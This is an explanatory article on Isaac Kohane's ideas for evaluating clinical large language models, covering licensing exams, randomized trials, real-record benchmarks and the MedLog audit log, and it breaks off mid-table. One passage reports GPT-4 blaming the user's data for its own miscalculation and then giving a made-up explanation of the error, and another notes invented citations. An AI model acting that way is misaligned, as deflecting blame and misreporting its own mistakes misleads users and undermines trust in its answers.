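# Isaac Kohane on how to evaluate large language models in clinical settings

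## Who is Isaac Kohane, and why does he think clinical language models need a new kind of test?

Isaac "Zak" Kohane is a computer scientist and a pediatric endocrinologist, a doctor who treats hormone disorders in children. He chairs Harvard Medical School's Department of Biomedical Informatics, which applies computing to medical and biological data. He is also the first editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*, a journal on artificial intelligence in medicine from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Since late 2022, much of his public work has concerned large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. He wants to know what evidence would show that such a model is fit for patient care. He thinks medicine's existing methods for testing machines and for testing doctors don't quite suit these models.

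### Training in medicine and computer science

Kohane grew up in Geneva and went to Brown University, where he majored in biology and took a computer science class in 1977. Medical school unsettled him because he had expected something like a science and found something closer to an art, he recalls in the about Digital Health interview *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (2026). He paused his medical training for a doctorate in computer science under Peter Szolovits, an MIT professor already working on clinical AI, and finished it in 1987. Szolovits then told him to complete his clinical training, because physicians had little respect for computer scientists without it. Kohane did, and chose endocrinology partly for its feedback loops, which drew mathematically minded people.

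The doctorate also left him wary. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*, a 2023 podcast interview, he describes the 1980s as a heyday of overstated promises, followed by a slump in interest known as an AI winter. He said in Community Health Center's *NEJM's 1st AI Editor on Tech's Pluses & Minuses* (2023) that automated reading of a heart scan would have counted as "medical AI" in the 1980s. By 2023 the term meant going through a patient's record and producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain what is wrong. A correct answer is much easier to define for a heart scan than for a differential diagnosis.

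### Early access to GPT-4

In October 2022 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, emailed Kohane, promising that a phone call would be worth his while. Lee had been trying out an unreleased OpenAI model codenamed Davinci3, later released as GPT-4. Lee said he lacked the medical expertise to judge it, according to the transcript of a spring 2023 Harvard talk from the Countway Library. Kohane told the same audience that he first wondered what game Lee was playing.

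Then he got access himself. He gave the model a case from his own practice, a newborn with ambiguous genitalia and no testes that a doctor could feel. The model proposed each next step and Kohane typed in the result, continuing through imaging and hormone tests to a molecular diagnosis of 11-hydroxylase deficiency, a rare enzyme defect. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would be surprised if one in a hundred random doctors could do the same.

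Another of his trials provides more interesting evidence. Kohane runs the coordinating center of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of American hospitals that takes patients other doctors have failed to diagnose and diagnoses about 34 percent of them. He gave GPT-4 a list of a patient's mutated genes (five in one account, ten in another) and asked which was responsible. Its first choice was the gene his colleagues had identified through laboratory work, including a fruit fly model of the disease. They had not yet published the finding, so GPT-4 could hardly have learned it from a paper. Still, this is only one case, and a random guess among five genes would be right one time in five.

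Kohane also saw GPT-4 fail at a calculation that a spreadsheet can do. He entered ten days of a patient's salt intake and blood pressure and asked for the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. GPT-4 gave 0.88, but the correct value is 0.97. When he objected, the reply suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly or used a different formula. The replies acknowledged the error only after he pasted in the output of a statistics program, and they included a story about having forgotten to square a term.

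### The 2023 book and the Microsoft connection

The exchange about salt appears in Lee, Goldberg and Kohane's *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, published in April 2023. Lee wrote the opening chapters. Kohane's chapters include "Trust but Verify", on how one might establish that GPT-4 is reliable, and "Smarter Science", on research. Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist, wrote about the patient's perspective. All three argue that GPT-4 could greatly improve medicine, that its risks mean testing must start at once on the widest possible scale, and that as many people as possible should have access.

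Lee had a stake in the subject as a corporate vice president at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. He writes that both companies had assigned him to find out what the new model might do to healthcare. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the foreword. Lee discloses in his chapter that Microsoft bought Nuance, which makes software for clinical paperwork, in 2021. The authors state in a note that Harvard Medical School, Microsoft and OpenAI had no editorial control. According to Lee, Microsoft's publicity staff hated the idea of the book, and he himself worried that readers would take it for a sales pitch. In 2025 the three co-authors revisited their predictions on a Microsoft Research podcast.

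The authors' note explains who controlled the text, but the companies still decided who could try the model. By the time the book came out, nobody could repeat the early sessions because OpenAI had altered the model. Such a version change, sometimes made under the same product name, could be an improvement. Davinci3 had put a body mass index of 14.8 into the medical note of a patient whose weight appeared nowhere in the conversation, and the released GPT-4 did not make that mistake on the same example. But Kohane missed the older version, which had argued with him about diagnoses.

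The choice of examples also matters. Lee says the book mostly prints the model's first response to each prompt, to avoid picking the best of several. But Kohane ran hundreds of scenarios, and only a few appear in the book. The book, which its authors call a work in progress, records what three well-placed people saw and can't supply the large-scale testing they ask for.

### How researchers tested earlier clinical AI

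Before GPT-4, most AI models in medicine did one job each. Kohane's usual example is a model that reads photographs of the back of the eye for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that diabetes often causes. Evaluators can plan a test of such a model almost completely in advance. They decide which patients qualify, what question the model must answer (whether this eye shows the disease), who supplies the right answer, and what counts as success. For example, a 2018 trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, the first entry in Oregon Health & Science University's *AI References* reading list, tested an autonomous diagnostic system for diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices. Kohane also gives the example of detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has handled both drugs and these "AI widgets" in this way.

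In a prospective study, researchers plan the study before they collect the data, then follow what happens. A randomized controlled trial is a prospective study that assigns participants by chance to use a tool or not. Any such study needs a comparator, which is what the researchers measure the tool against, such as an expert, an average doctor, or no care. The choice of comparator can decide the result, since a tool that does worse than a specialist may still be far better than no care.

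The older way of testing narrow tools made clear what was being checked, but it didn't guarantee that a tool would work well in use. The most common worry is dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on, which can lower its accuracy. Medicine@Brown reports that emergency doctors at Brown tried an early version of an algorithm that screens for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They never used it to direct care and eventually dropped it, partly because its decisions made little sense to them. Users of a later version are advised to train it on their own patients, which takes time and staff.

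### What changes with a general-purpose model

GPT-4 is a general-purpose model that nobody built specifically for medicine, and people can ask it about any condition or task. Every part of the test setup is therefore less defined than it was for the retina. In Kohane's example, a patient comes in with a cough. The doctor's first question is about the cough, but within a few turns the conversation can move to any other part of diagnosis or treatment, so evaluators can't list the questions beforehand or say which patients the test should cover.

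The right answer also becomes harder to define. During the newborn case, Kohane disagreed with one of the model's suggestions. The model named a rare condition under which the suggestion would be correct, and Kohane replied that his own explanation was more probable. Both points were sound, so an examiner with an answer key would have had trouble scoring the exchange. Such exchanges are a good part of what doctors want from a colleague.

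At the Harvard talk, Kohane also raised the problem that he did not know what medical text GPT-4 had been trained on. If much of it came from Southeast Asia, he said, the advice might reflect how doctors practice there rather than in Boston. An evaluator of a retina model can ask for the training photographs, but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's sources, and the model could answer questions on any subject.

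His response, in the book and in The Cognitive Revolution interview, was to set out four ways of thinking about a model like this:

- Trial: test it like a drug, by giving it to some people and not to others and comparing how they fare.
- Trainee: examine it like a medical student, with the same battery of tests.
- Partner: use it as an assistant to a doctor who checks its work.
- Torchbearer: look to it for discoveries that no human has made.

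He is skeptical of using a trial to evaluate a model that covers so much and keeps changing. Greenspun (2023), a friend of two of the book's authors, summarizes the reasoning in a blog post, *New book on ChatGPT in medicine*, by saying that the FDA probably couldn't run a trial to approve an individual doctor either. The trainee approach uses existing tests. Doctors must pass a licensing exam to practice, which in the US is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Many of its questions are vignettes, short written patient cases that can test a doctor or a model. AI researchers compare models using a similar tool, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPT-4 did very well on the exam questions, but Kohane doubts that passing means the same for a machine as for a person.

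In 2023 he recommended the remaining option, AI as a partner. He bases this on a memory from his training, when the doctors in a clinic would meet at the end of the day and go over everyone's patients. He told the Harvard audience that they would change the plan for four or five of perhaps thirty patients because of something a colleague said. Financial pressure has since ended the practice, and he thinks an AI that listens in and reads the notes could bring back the second look. Shaywitz (2023), in *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man*, highlights Kohane's condition that nobody should use GPT-4 in medical settings "without direct human supervision". Kohane also says in the book that GPT-4 performs better clinically than many doctors he has observed. He still wants supervision because people can assume a good deal of common sense and shared values in a human doctor, but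 not in GPT-4.

In 2023, Kohane did not see GPT-4 as a torchbearer, because he thought it could not independently come up with treatment hypotheses likely to survive clinical trials. But he expected a later model that also took in protein structures, genetics and trial data to be the central tool of biomedical research by the mid-2030s.

The list mixes ways of finding out whether a model is good enough (a trial and an examination) with jobs that one might give it (partner and torchbearer). So even if the model is given the job of partner, someone still has to find out whether doctors who work with it do better than doctors who don't, and whether they catch its mistakes.

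### Why he first refused to start a journal

About seven years before the 2026 interview, the leadership of the *New England Journal of Medicine* asked Kohane to start a journal on AI. He declined because he thought the research of the day would interest AI researchers but not practicing physicians. When they asked again, he agreed. He has given two dates for this, 2020 in one account and about three and a half years before August 2026 in another, which would be early 2023. The earlier date fits better because in both accounts he had agreed before Lee's email of October 2022. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he made the decision well before the announcement. So *NEJM AI* did not begin as a response to language models, though they soon became a large part of its purpose.

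Kohane also told *about Digital Health* that *NEJM AI*'s first issue came out in January 2023, but that can't be right. In March 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Beam, Drazen and colleagues, 2023), an editorial that Kohane co-signed, announced the launch for 2024. That spring, a column in the Timmerman Report still called the journal "soon-to-be-launched". NEJM Group announced the launch on 12 December 2023 in *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023). Kohane probably meant January 2024. By then GPT-4 had been public for most of a year, and doctors had started using it without waiting for a journal to assess it.

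Kohane's stated reason for the journal is that medicine needs "clinical grade validation" of AI tools and it isn't obvious where in society anyone will do it. He wanted the journal to be one such place and hoped for many more. He doesn't define "clinical grade validation" precisely. Harvard Medical School's *HMS Biomedical Informatics Pioneer Named Editor-in-Chief of New AI Journal* describes the mission as publishing rigorous evidence that can inform clinical and regulatory decisions. In the launch announcement, Kohane promised to judge which tools are ready for use by the same standards as the flagship journal. That promise is slightly at odds with his doubts about testing GPT-4 like a drug, since the flagship is best known for drug trials.

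### Doctors who did not wait

Almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, Kohane heard that doctors were using it unofficially. An immunologist told him he was using it for second opinions on his patients' workups, and other doctors were using it to write letters asking insurers to approve treatment. Greenspun describes a neighbor in primary care who used ChatGPT every day to summarize hospital discharge notes and would have paid $1,000 a month for it. The book opens with a fictional young doctor who consults GPT-4 daily although her hospital's administrators do not condone it.

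By December 2025 Kohane thought this had become normal. In most hospitals, he said, a visitor will see screens at nursing stations open to an AI that no hospital authority has reviewed. His main example was OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions. Doctors love it, he said, and keep using it even though they know that it sometimes makes things up and no hospital has approved it. He contrasted it with image-reading models for dermatology, radiology and pathology, which were performing well by 2018 but which hospitals still do not use widely.

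These are one well-connected man's observations, not a survey, and "no hospital" is a large claim. But if the contrast is even roughly right, good test results did little to get the older tools into use, and OpenEvidence came into use without them.

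## Why does he doubt exam scores, and what does he want tested instead?

The trainee approach is appealing because medical schools and licensing boards already have to judge people who may encounter any medical condition. Peter Lee opens *Navigating medical education in the era of generative AI*, his 2025 podcast episode with Cheatham and Chen, by reading a passage about this approach from Kohane's chapter "Trust but Verify." In it, Kohane writes that GPT-4 answers more than 90 percent of licensing questions correctly, and asks whether that should comfort anyone who wants to use it in medicine. He finds the score impressive, but his first doubt is about what an exam leaves untested.

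### What a licensing exam takes for granted

An exam asks a few hundred questions, and the examiners infer that someone who answers most of them knows most of the rest of medicine. But a license lets its holder do much more than answer questions, and for that the examiners rely on things they never test. A human candidate has probably been ill, had sick relatives, and spent years watching how frightened people make decisions. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, described this to Kohane as relying on assumptions about how people will act, which nobody can make about an AI, and Kohane agreed. So the same score is weaker evidence about a model than about a student, even if the model knows more medicine.

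Kohane gives the example of a cancer patient who has a wedding to attend in six months. Suppose one treatment offers a better chance of living another year, and another offers a better chance of being well at the wedding. An exam question about which treatment prolongs survival has one right answer, and a model may well give it, but that treatment could be wrong for this patient. To find out, a doctor has to think to ask about the next six months and then accept a choice that may shorten the patient's life. Kohane said in 2023 that language models could not yet handle that conversation because they lacked common sense and "human grounding".

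The example does show a gap in the exam, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-4, since Kohane doesn't mention having tried such a conversation with it. An examiner could write the wedding into a vignette, but the candidate would then only have to read about it, and the hard part is asking. Licensing boards also assume, without testing it, that human doctors will ask, and many don't.

### GPT-4's scores in 2023

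In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori, King and three colleagues, all at Microsoft or OpenAI, tested a text-only version of GPT-4 on two sets of official USMLE practice material, 2,549 questions in all. The model got about 84 percent right on each set when given only the question, and about 87 percent when first given five sample questions with their answers. Human candidates need roughly 60 percent to pass. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored between 49 and 59 percent. Only one of GPT-4's scores on individual steps of the exam exceeded 90 percent, so the book's figure is slightly high by this measure.

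About one question in seven referred to a photograph, chart or other image that the model never received. The model still answered between 68 and 80 percent of these correctly. One question described a man with ten years of heartburn and mentioned a photograph of his esophagus, but the history alone pointed to the answer. A well-prepared student could also have answered it without the photograph. Still, the question seemed to test whether someone could read an endoscopy picture, when it only required interpreting the history.

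The researchers bought the questions from one of the organizations that run the exam, which makes it less likely, though not impossible, that the questions were in GPT-4's training data. They also limited the model's replies to a single answer letter. That makes scoring easy, but it rules out many of the errors a written answer can contain.

Some of the people who first relied on these scores are now embarrassed by them. Morgan Cheatham, a doctor and investor who co-wrote the first paper to show that ChatGPT could pass the USMLE, told Lee that the field had spent six months thinking the exam was the right benchmark. Lee replied that the first thing he tried on GPT-4 was the Step 1 exam, and that he now feels silly about it. OpenEvidence, a newer product, shows the problem more plainly. It scored 100 percent on the USMLE but under 45 percent on a harder set of questions in an unpublished study,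 according to an NBC News report relayed in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

### Better than many doctors, but supervised

Labenz asked Kohane how GPT-4 could be better than many doctors and still need direct human supervision. Kohane answered by comparing it with ordinary doctors. He told an old joke, that the person who graduates at the bottom of a medical school class is called "doctor". Half of all doctors are worse than the other half, and he was convinced that GPT-4 could bring the weaker half much closer to the stronger.

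He wants GPT-4 supervised because occasionally, when the stakes were huge, it could argue for something that was wrong or dismiss something that mattered to the patient. A model can do better than most doctors on a typical case and still be more dangerous than a mediocre doctor on an unusual one. An average score would reflect how well it handles typical cases but wouldn't show that danger.

The doctors Kohane expects to gain most from GPT-4 are also the least equipped to catch its mistakes. He also says that people who know more get more out of the model because they ask it better questions, which would favor the stronger half of doctors. Only comparing doctors working with and without GPT-4 could show which effect is larger.

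### Kohane's own tests

Kohane advises anyone judging such a model to try it on real examples from their own work rather than rely on what other people say it does. His own scenarios ranged from initial screening and management questions to billing codes. He asked friends what they had recently asked their doctors and put those questions to GPT-4. To test it for research, he listed every part of clinical and basic biomedical work he could think of and tried questions from each. The model did wonderfully in some areas and was clearly not ready in others.

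This covers far more of a doctor's day than a licensing exam does. It can also test the steps of a case in order. In the newborn's case, GPT-4 received each result only after proposing the investigation, whereas a typical exam vignette supplies all the findings at once. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, call for formal benchmarks that similarly assess the reasoning, the safety of each step and the sensible use of resources as well as the final answer. A model that ordered ten needless scans before reaching the right diagnosis would score badly on such a benchmark, even though it would do well on an exam.

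Kohane's cases are weak evidence, however. He picked them and was the only judge of the replies. He also knew the answers beforehand, so he could have steered the conversations toward them without meaning to. He knew which advice came from the model, and no doctor worked through the same cases for comparison. His one-in-a-hundred estimate for the newborn's case is a guess, and random doctors are a weak comparison for a condition that pediatric endocrinologists train to recognize.

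GPT-4 may also have drawn on its training text. Kohane observes that if many people discuss a subject, GPT-4 will know about it. The newborn's enzyme defect is rare, but textbooks describe it, so the model may have been following a standard workup. The unpublished gene finding is a better test in this respect, though earlier papers on what the gene does could still have pointed to it. Lee and colleagues also say they often shortened GPT-4's responses, though they never altered them, so readers of the book can't check everything for themselves.

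Informal trials like these can show that a model succeeds or fails at a task, as GPT-4 failed at the salt calculation, but they can't show how often it does either.

### Sixty-four questions from Stanford

In the same spring, a Stanford group tried to measure how often GPT-4 gives doctors good advice. An article by Lee and others in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had presented promising examples of such advice, and the group objected that it offered no numbers. The same objection applies to Kohane's cases. Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023) gives the group's preliminary results.

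The group drew 64 questions from about 150 that had come up during patient care at Stanford. A consultation service had already answered each one by analyzing the hospital's records. One question was whether adults who take ibuprofen have a different peak blood glucose from those who take acetaminophen. Twelve clinicians then compared the models' first answers with the service's reports. They judged whether anything in an answer was wrong enough to harm a patient, and whether the answer would lead them to the same action as the report.

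| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 91% | 93% |
| Agreed with the known answer | 21% | 41% |
| Clinicians could not assess agreement | 27% | 29% |

The clinicians saw disagreement in the remaining 30 percent or so of GPT-4's answers. Of the answers they could assess, about 58 percent agreed with the service. A disagreement wasn't necessarily a mistake by the model. The "known answer" came from one hospital's records, which GPT-4 had never seen, and doctors presumably sent the service questions they couldn't easily look up. The 41 percent therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4 was right about medicine in general.

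It is still far from 84 percent. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft contributed to both evaluations, so the gap probably doesn't come from one group favoring the technology and the other opposing it. The clinicians marked answers as harmful mainly because they contained invented citations, and a model that can reply only with a letter can't invent one. The group also asked GPT-4 the same questions repeatedly over several days and got noticeably different wording, with an average score of 0.29 on a measure of overlap where identical texts score 1. The advice can stay the same when the wording changes, and in the ibuprofen example both replies said in effect that the difference hardly matters.

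### Tests built on patient records

Few other researchers have used questions from actual care, as Stanford did. *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2025), covers 519 evaluations of language models in health care from January 2022 to February 2024. One in 20 used data from real patients, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4 percent, and only 1.2 percent looked at calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The reviewers repeat a comparison that likens testing a model on exam questions to certifying a car as roadworthy by giving it a multiple-choice questionnaire.

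The one-in-20 figure is now old, and some fields have done better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a later review limited to eye care, 45 of 187 studies (24.1 percent) used real patient data, and another 48 gave too little detail to tell. But question answering still dominates. It accounted for 56.7 percent of the 157 studies in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of models that look up material before they answer.

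In 2025 Kohane's journal, *NEJM AI*, published "It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark" by Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer, a blunt call to give up exams as benchmarks. Kohane did not co-write it. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), a Stanford-led paper in *Nature Medicine*, cites the article for the point that exam questions leave out important parts of real diagnosis, such as picking the relevant details out of a patient's record.

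MedHELM is the team's attempt at a replacement. With the help of 29 clinicians, they divided medical work into 121 tasks and assembled 37 benchmarks to cover the main groups of tasks. They created 13 of the benchmarks themselves, including 12 based on patient records, and kept some datasets private so that developers couldn't train on them. They then tested nine models, which newer ones have since overtaken. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on communicating with patients, 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes, 0.63 to 0.77 on clinical decisions and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. They were consistently poor at medical calculations, database queries and billing codes. Kohane had already run into the weakness in calculation with his salt data, and a high USMLE score would not have revealed it.

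The gap between notes and administration may partly reflect how they were scored. A jury of three language models graded the notes, while most of the administrative benchmarks required an exact match with the right answer. The team checked the jury against clinicians on only 56 answers. Their agreement was modest (0.47, where 1 is perfect), though slightly higher than the agreement among clinicians (0.43). MedHELM also has no common human baseline, so it can't show whether 0.6 on administration is better or worse than a hospital's billing staff would score.

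A 2026 study in *Science* does compare a model with human doctors. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes how researchers led from Harvard and Stanford used the unaltered health records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency room. A model from OpenAI's o1 series and human doctors each gave a second opinion at initial triage, at first contact with a physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors graded the opinions without knowing which came from the model. The model matched or beat the doctors at every stage, and its lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available.

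This study corrects much of what was wrong with Kohane's informal tests, and its results support his high opinion of what these models can do. The results also slightly strengthen the case for exams. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says the study's basic claim is that the models' diagnostic performance isn't just an artifact of vignettes. Their performance held up on messy records, at least for diagnosis in this emergency room.

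Real records contain contradictions, abbreviations and irrelevant detail that examiners normally remove. But clinicians have already examined the patient and decided what to write in the record. Rodman says the models are very good at putting together information that a physician has curated but poor at the rest of the job, such as noticing hesitation in a patient's voice or phoning someone for more history. The wedding would be in the chart only if somebody had asked about it. The 76 cases also didn't test the decisions that matter most in an emergency room, which often concern where a patient should go and what to do right away. Nobody acted on the model's opinions, so they could not have affected how the patients fared.

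### What doctors ask

Kohane's two best-known successes with GPT-4 are both diagnoses, and the *Science* study's main result also concerns diagnosis, but doctors mostly ask AI about other things. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 *JAMA* paper on about 270 million questions that clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Of those questions, 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment and management, and 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis. Among physicians, treatment and management made up a third of all questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026).

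These figures come from one product, and doctors may well take diagnostic puzzles to a different one. A language model sorted the questions by topic, and three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence. Even so, treatment questions are the most common by a wide margin. Kohane's wedding example, which is about choosing a treatment, is closer to what doctors ask about than the cases that amazed him.

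The paper is also relevant to his demand for supervision, because between 35 and 88 percent of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary for Swiss doctors, warns that clinicians therefore often consult the tool where they find its answers hardest to check. A clinician is supervising the tool in all these cases, but often asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

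*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from such questions. It reports a blinded evaluation of several AI tools on 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence. The idea is much like Kohane's collection of his friends' questions, but there are more judges and, unlike him, they don't know which tool gave which answer.

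### What exams are still good for

Exams take little work to score. Nori and colleagues could score thousands of answers automatically, while the Stanford group needed twelve clinicians for 64 questions. Models and people can also take the same exam, so researchers can compare different models or versions of one model, and can check scores against the pass mark for human candidates. An answer key lets researchers check calibration, which MedHELM does not systematically assess. Nori and colleagues checked it and found GPT-4 much better than GPT-3.5 at predicting whether its own answers were correct.

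Exam rankings sometimes carry over to real questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and another medical product. The general-purpose models did better on both standard benchmarks and 100 questions from physicians. Reviewers graded the answers for correctness and safety as well as clarity, though they may have favored fluent prose.

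Exams are most useful for exposing what a model doesn't know. GPT-3.5 fell short of the usual pass mark in 2023, which was a good reason not to rely on it for medical knowledge, whatever its common sense, values or other qualities. A passing score is reassuring only if we can also assume common sense and shared values. It also no longer helps a hospital choose between models, because the best ones now get about 99 percent on exam-style benchmarks.

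## Can a model that answers anything and keeps changing be tested in a trial?

A trial would avoid many of the problems with exams, because it can measure how patients fare. But in 2023 Kohane thought that testing GPT-4 like a drug would not work. By the end of that year, researchers had begun randomized controlled trials of doctors using GPT-4. In 2024 Kohane published an essay on what AI should be compared with.

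### His case against a trial in 2023

Kohane told The Cognitive Revolution that a trial of GPT-4 would have to cover every disease and might need hundreds of thousands of patients, because a conversation with the model can lead anywhere in medicine. The result would also depend on where the trial took place, since GPT-4 might help doctors in Boston, who have plenty of health technology, quite differently from doctors in China, where he said there was almost no primary care. People in the control group would hear about the model and start using it. The GPT-4 he was using in April 2023 also differed from the version he had used in October 2022, so a successful trial of one version would not show that the next one worked.

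He made an exception for narrow uses such as screening, though he suspected that purpose-built tools might do those jobs better. Tradeoffs describes a randomized trial of one such tool, which reads echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart), using 3,495 scans. Cardiologists made clinically significant changes to human sonographers' readings more than twice as often as to the AI's. Everyone involved knew beforehand what a good reading was.

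Labenz, the interviewer, wasn't fully convinced. He asked why researchers couldn't just give GPT-4 to some people and see whether they got healthier. He had in mind an old RAND study that gave one group free health care and followed them for years. Kohane replied that if one health system had GPT-4 and another didn't, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the model or from the systems, however carefully researchers matched them. For-profit and academic hospitals, for example, already practice differently. He expected the result of such a comparison to be of little use.

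Kohane's objection holds for a comparison of two health systems, but Labenz's idea doesn't need one. Researchers can randomly assign many clinics, or individual doctors, to work with or without the model, which tends to even out the differences between them. They don't have to predict what people will ask, since they only count who gets better. But Kohane is right about the size of the effect. If the model makes a difference in only a few visits out of a hundred, the average over all visits will barely change.

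Researchers have since run something close to what Labenz proposed. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomized trial of an LLM-based decision-support system in Kenyan primary care clinics. The system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it did not affect treatment failure, the main outcome. So such a trial is possible, and its results can be less favorable than those of a test that measures only documentation. However, the results don't show how the system would perform in a Boston hospital.

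Keeping the control group away from AI has become harder since 2023. Kohane said in *Episode 69* of Few and Far Between (2026) that over half of American doctors, and 70 to 80 percent of young ones, use frontier models every day to make decisions. Those estimates may be too high. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 doctors in which 72 percent used generative AI for some purpose but only 35 percent used it for direct patient care.

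Even if 35 percent of the control group used a model, the trial would measure only 65 percent of the real effect, assuming everyone in the other group used it and it helped all users equally. The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect it measures, so this one would need about 2.4 times as many. With 80 percent of the control group using a model, it would need 25 times as many.

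### Different patients, different model

A tool that did well in a trial can do worse on the ward because the patients are different or because the model has changed. The first problem is called dataset shift. Kohane's example is the models that predicted, early in 2020, who was likely to die of COVID-19. The same models performed completely differently at hospitals a few hundred miles apart, where patients had different rates of obesity, for instance. A new version of a model could give different advice even for the same patients at the same hospital.

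In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a review Kohane co-wrote, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) attribute dataset shift to new medical practices, changing populations and new diseases. They recommend retraining models periodically and monitoring their output regularly. But retraining changes the model, so any earlier trial tested the old version. A hospital using a commercial general-purpose model may not decide when the model changes.

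To tell which problem it has, a hospital needs a record of which version gave which advice. Kohane called for such a record in the 2025 podcast with his co-authors, Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*. He worried about small, systematic errors. For example, a model might set doses of a drug 20 percent too high and raise the complication rate from 1 percent to 5 percent, and no single doctor would be likely to notice. His proposal, MedLog, would work like the flight recorder on an aircraft.

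Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), with Kohane as one of the two corresponding authors, set out the details of MedLog in *A global log for medical AI*. Each use of a model creates a record of the exact version, the input, the output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They tried MedLog on four tools in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. One warns intensive care staff in Bern when a patient is about to deteriorate. The records showed that its estimate of the risk fell as the latest laboratory results got older, even in patients who did deteriorate within eight hours, a pattern that staff at the bedside could not have seen. Another model, which predicts whether patients will turn up for appointments, performed worse in severe weather.

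Each of the four tools does one defined job, so MedLog has not yet been shown to work on a model that people can ask about anything. It also has no control group. A hospital could use it to learn that a new version recommends more scans, but not whether patients would have done better without the model.

### "Compared with What?"

In "Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, October 2024), Kohane calls rigorous trials important and asks what AI should be compared with. He told Few and Far Between that AI could be measured against an ideal system, in which patients can talk to their primary care doctor at once, or against the existing one, in which they are lucky to do so within six months. Even the doctors training at Mass General Brigham, Boston's largest health system, can't find a primary care doctor, because the practices have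 stopped taking new patients.

Kohane doesn't expect the shortage to end soon. According to *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes To Drive AI* (Shaywitz, 2024), when he visits medical schools and asks who is going into primary care, the answer is almost nobody. For someone with a worrying rash and months to wait, he said, AI is "better than no doctor for sure".

One objection to comparing a model with a six-month wait is that the test is too easy. Almost any sensible advice is better than none, so a model could beat the wait and still be much worse than a nurse. If health systems accepted that result as good enough, people without a doctor might never get one. A long wait is also not always the only alternative. Kohane has suggested that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, working with AI, could care for people who lack a doctor. He also speaks warmly of Doctronic, a company that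 offers patients a free AI session and then the option of an online doctor's appointment, which he says costs $36.

The right comparator depends on whose decision the trial is meant to inform. A patient with a rash tonight needs to know whether using the model is better than waiting, while a health system needs to know whether it is better than whatever else the money would buy, which might be nurses. A single trial could make both comparisons by having one group use the model, one see a nurse and one wait as usual.

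The essay's argument is also hard to reconcile with Kohane's demand for supervision, because by its reasoning the patients with the most to gain from AI are those with no doctor to check its answers. In 2026 he still recommended that patients use these models, but added that they work best for people who know what they are doing. Researchers running a trial of AI against no care would therefore have to count harms carefully, such as when a reassuring answer leads someone having a heart attack to stay at home.

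Kohane's views on trials in 2023 and 2024 differ mostly because he was talking about different trials. In 2023 he argued that no trial could certify GPT-4 for everything a doctor might ask it, though he expected people to try, and he accepted trials of narrow uses. A trial of AI advice for people waiting to see a primary care doctor avoids some of his 2023 objections because it has a defined group of patients and a clear comparator. It would still have to account for version changes and for control patients who consult a chatbot while they wait. His emphasis also changed, from why trials would fail to how to make them fair.

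### GPT-4 as a partner

In 2023, Kohane favored using GPT-4 as a partner to a doctor who checks its work. In two randomized trials directly relevant to this use, doctors from general specialties worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six diagnostic vignettes. For each vignette, the doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 doctors worked on five cases about management, meaning what to do for the patient.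 The doctors received the facts of each case in stages. The researchers also tested GPT-4 alone on the cases.

| | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
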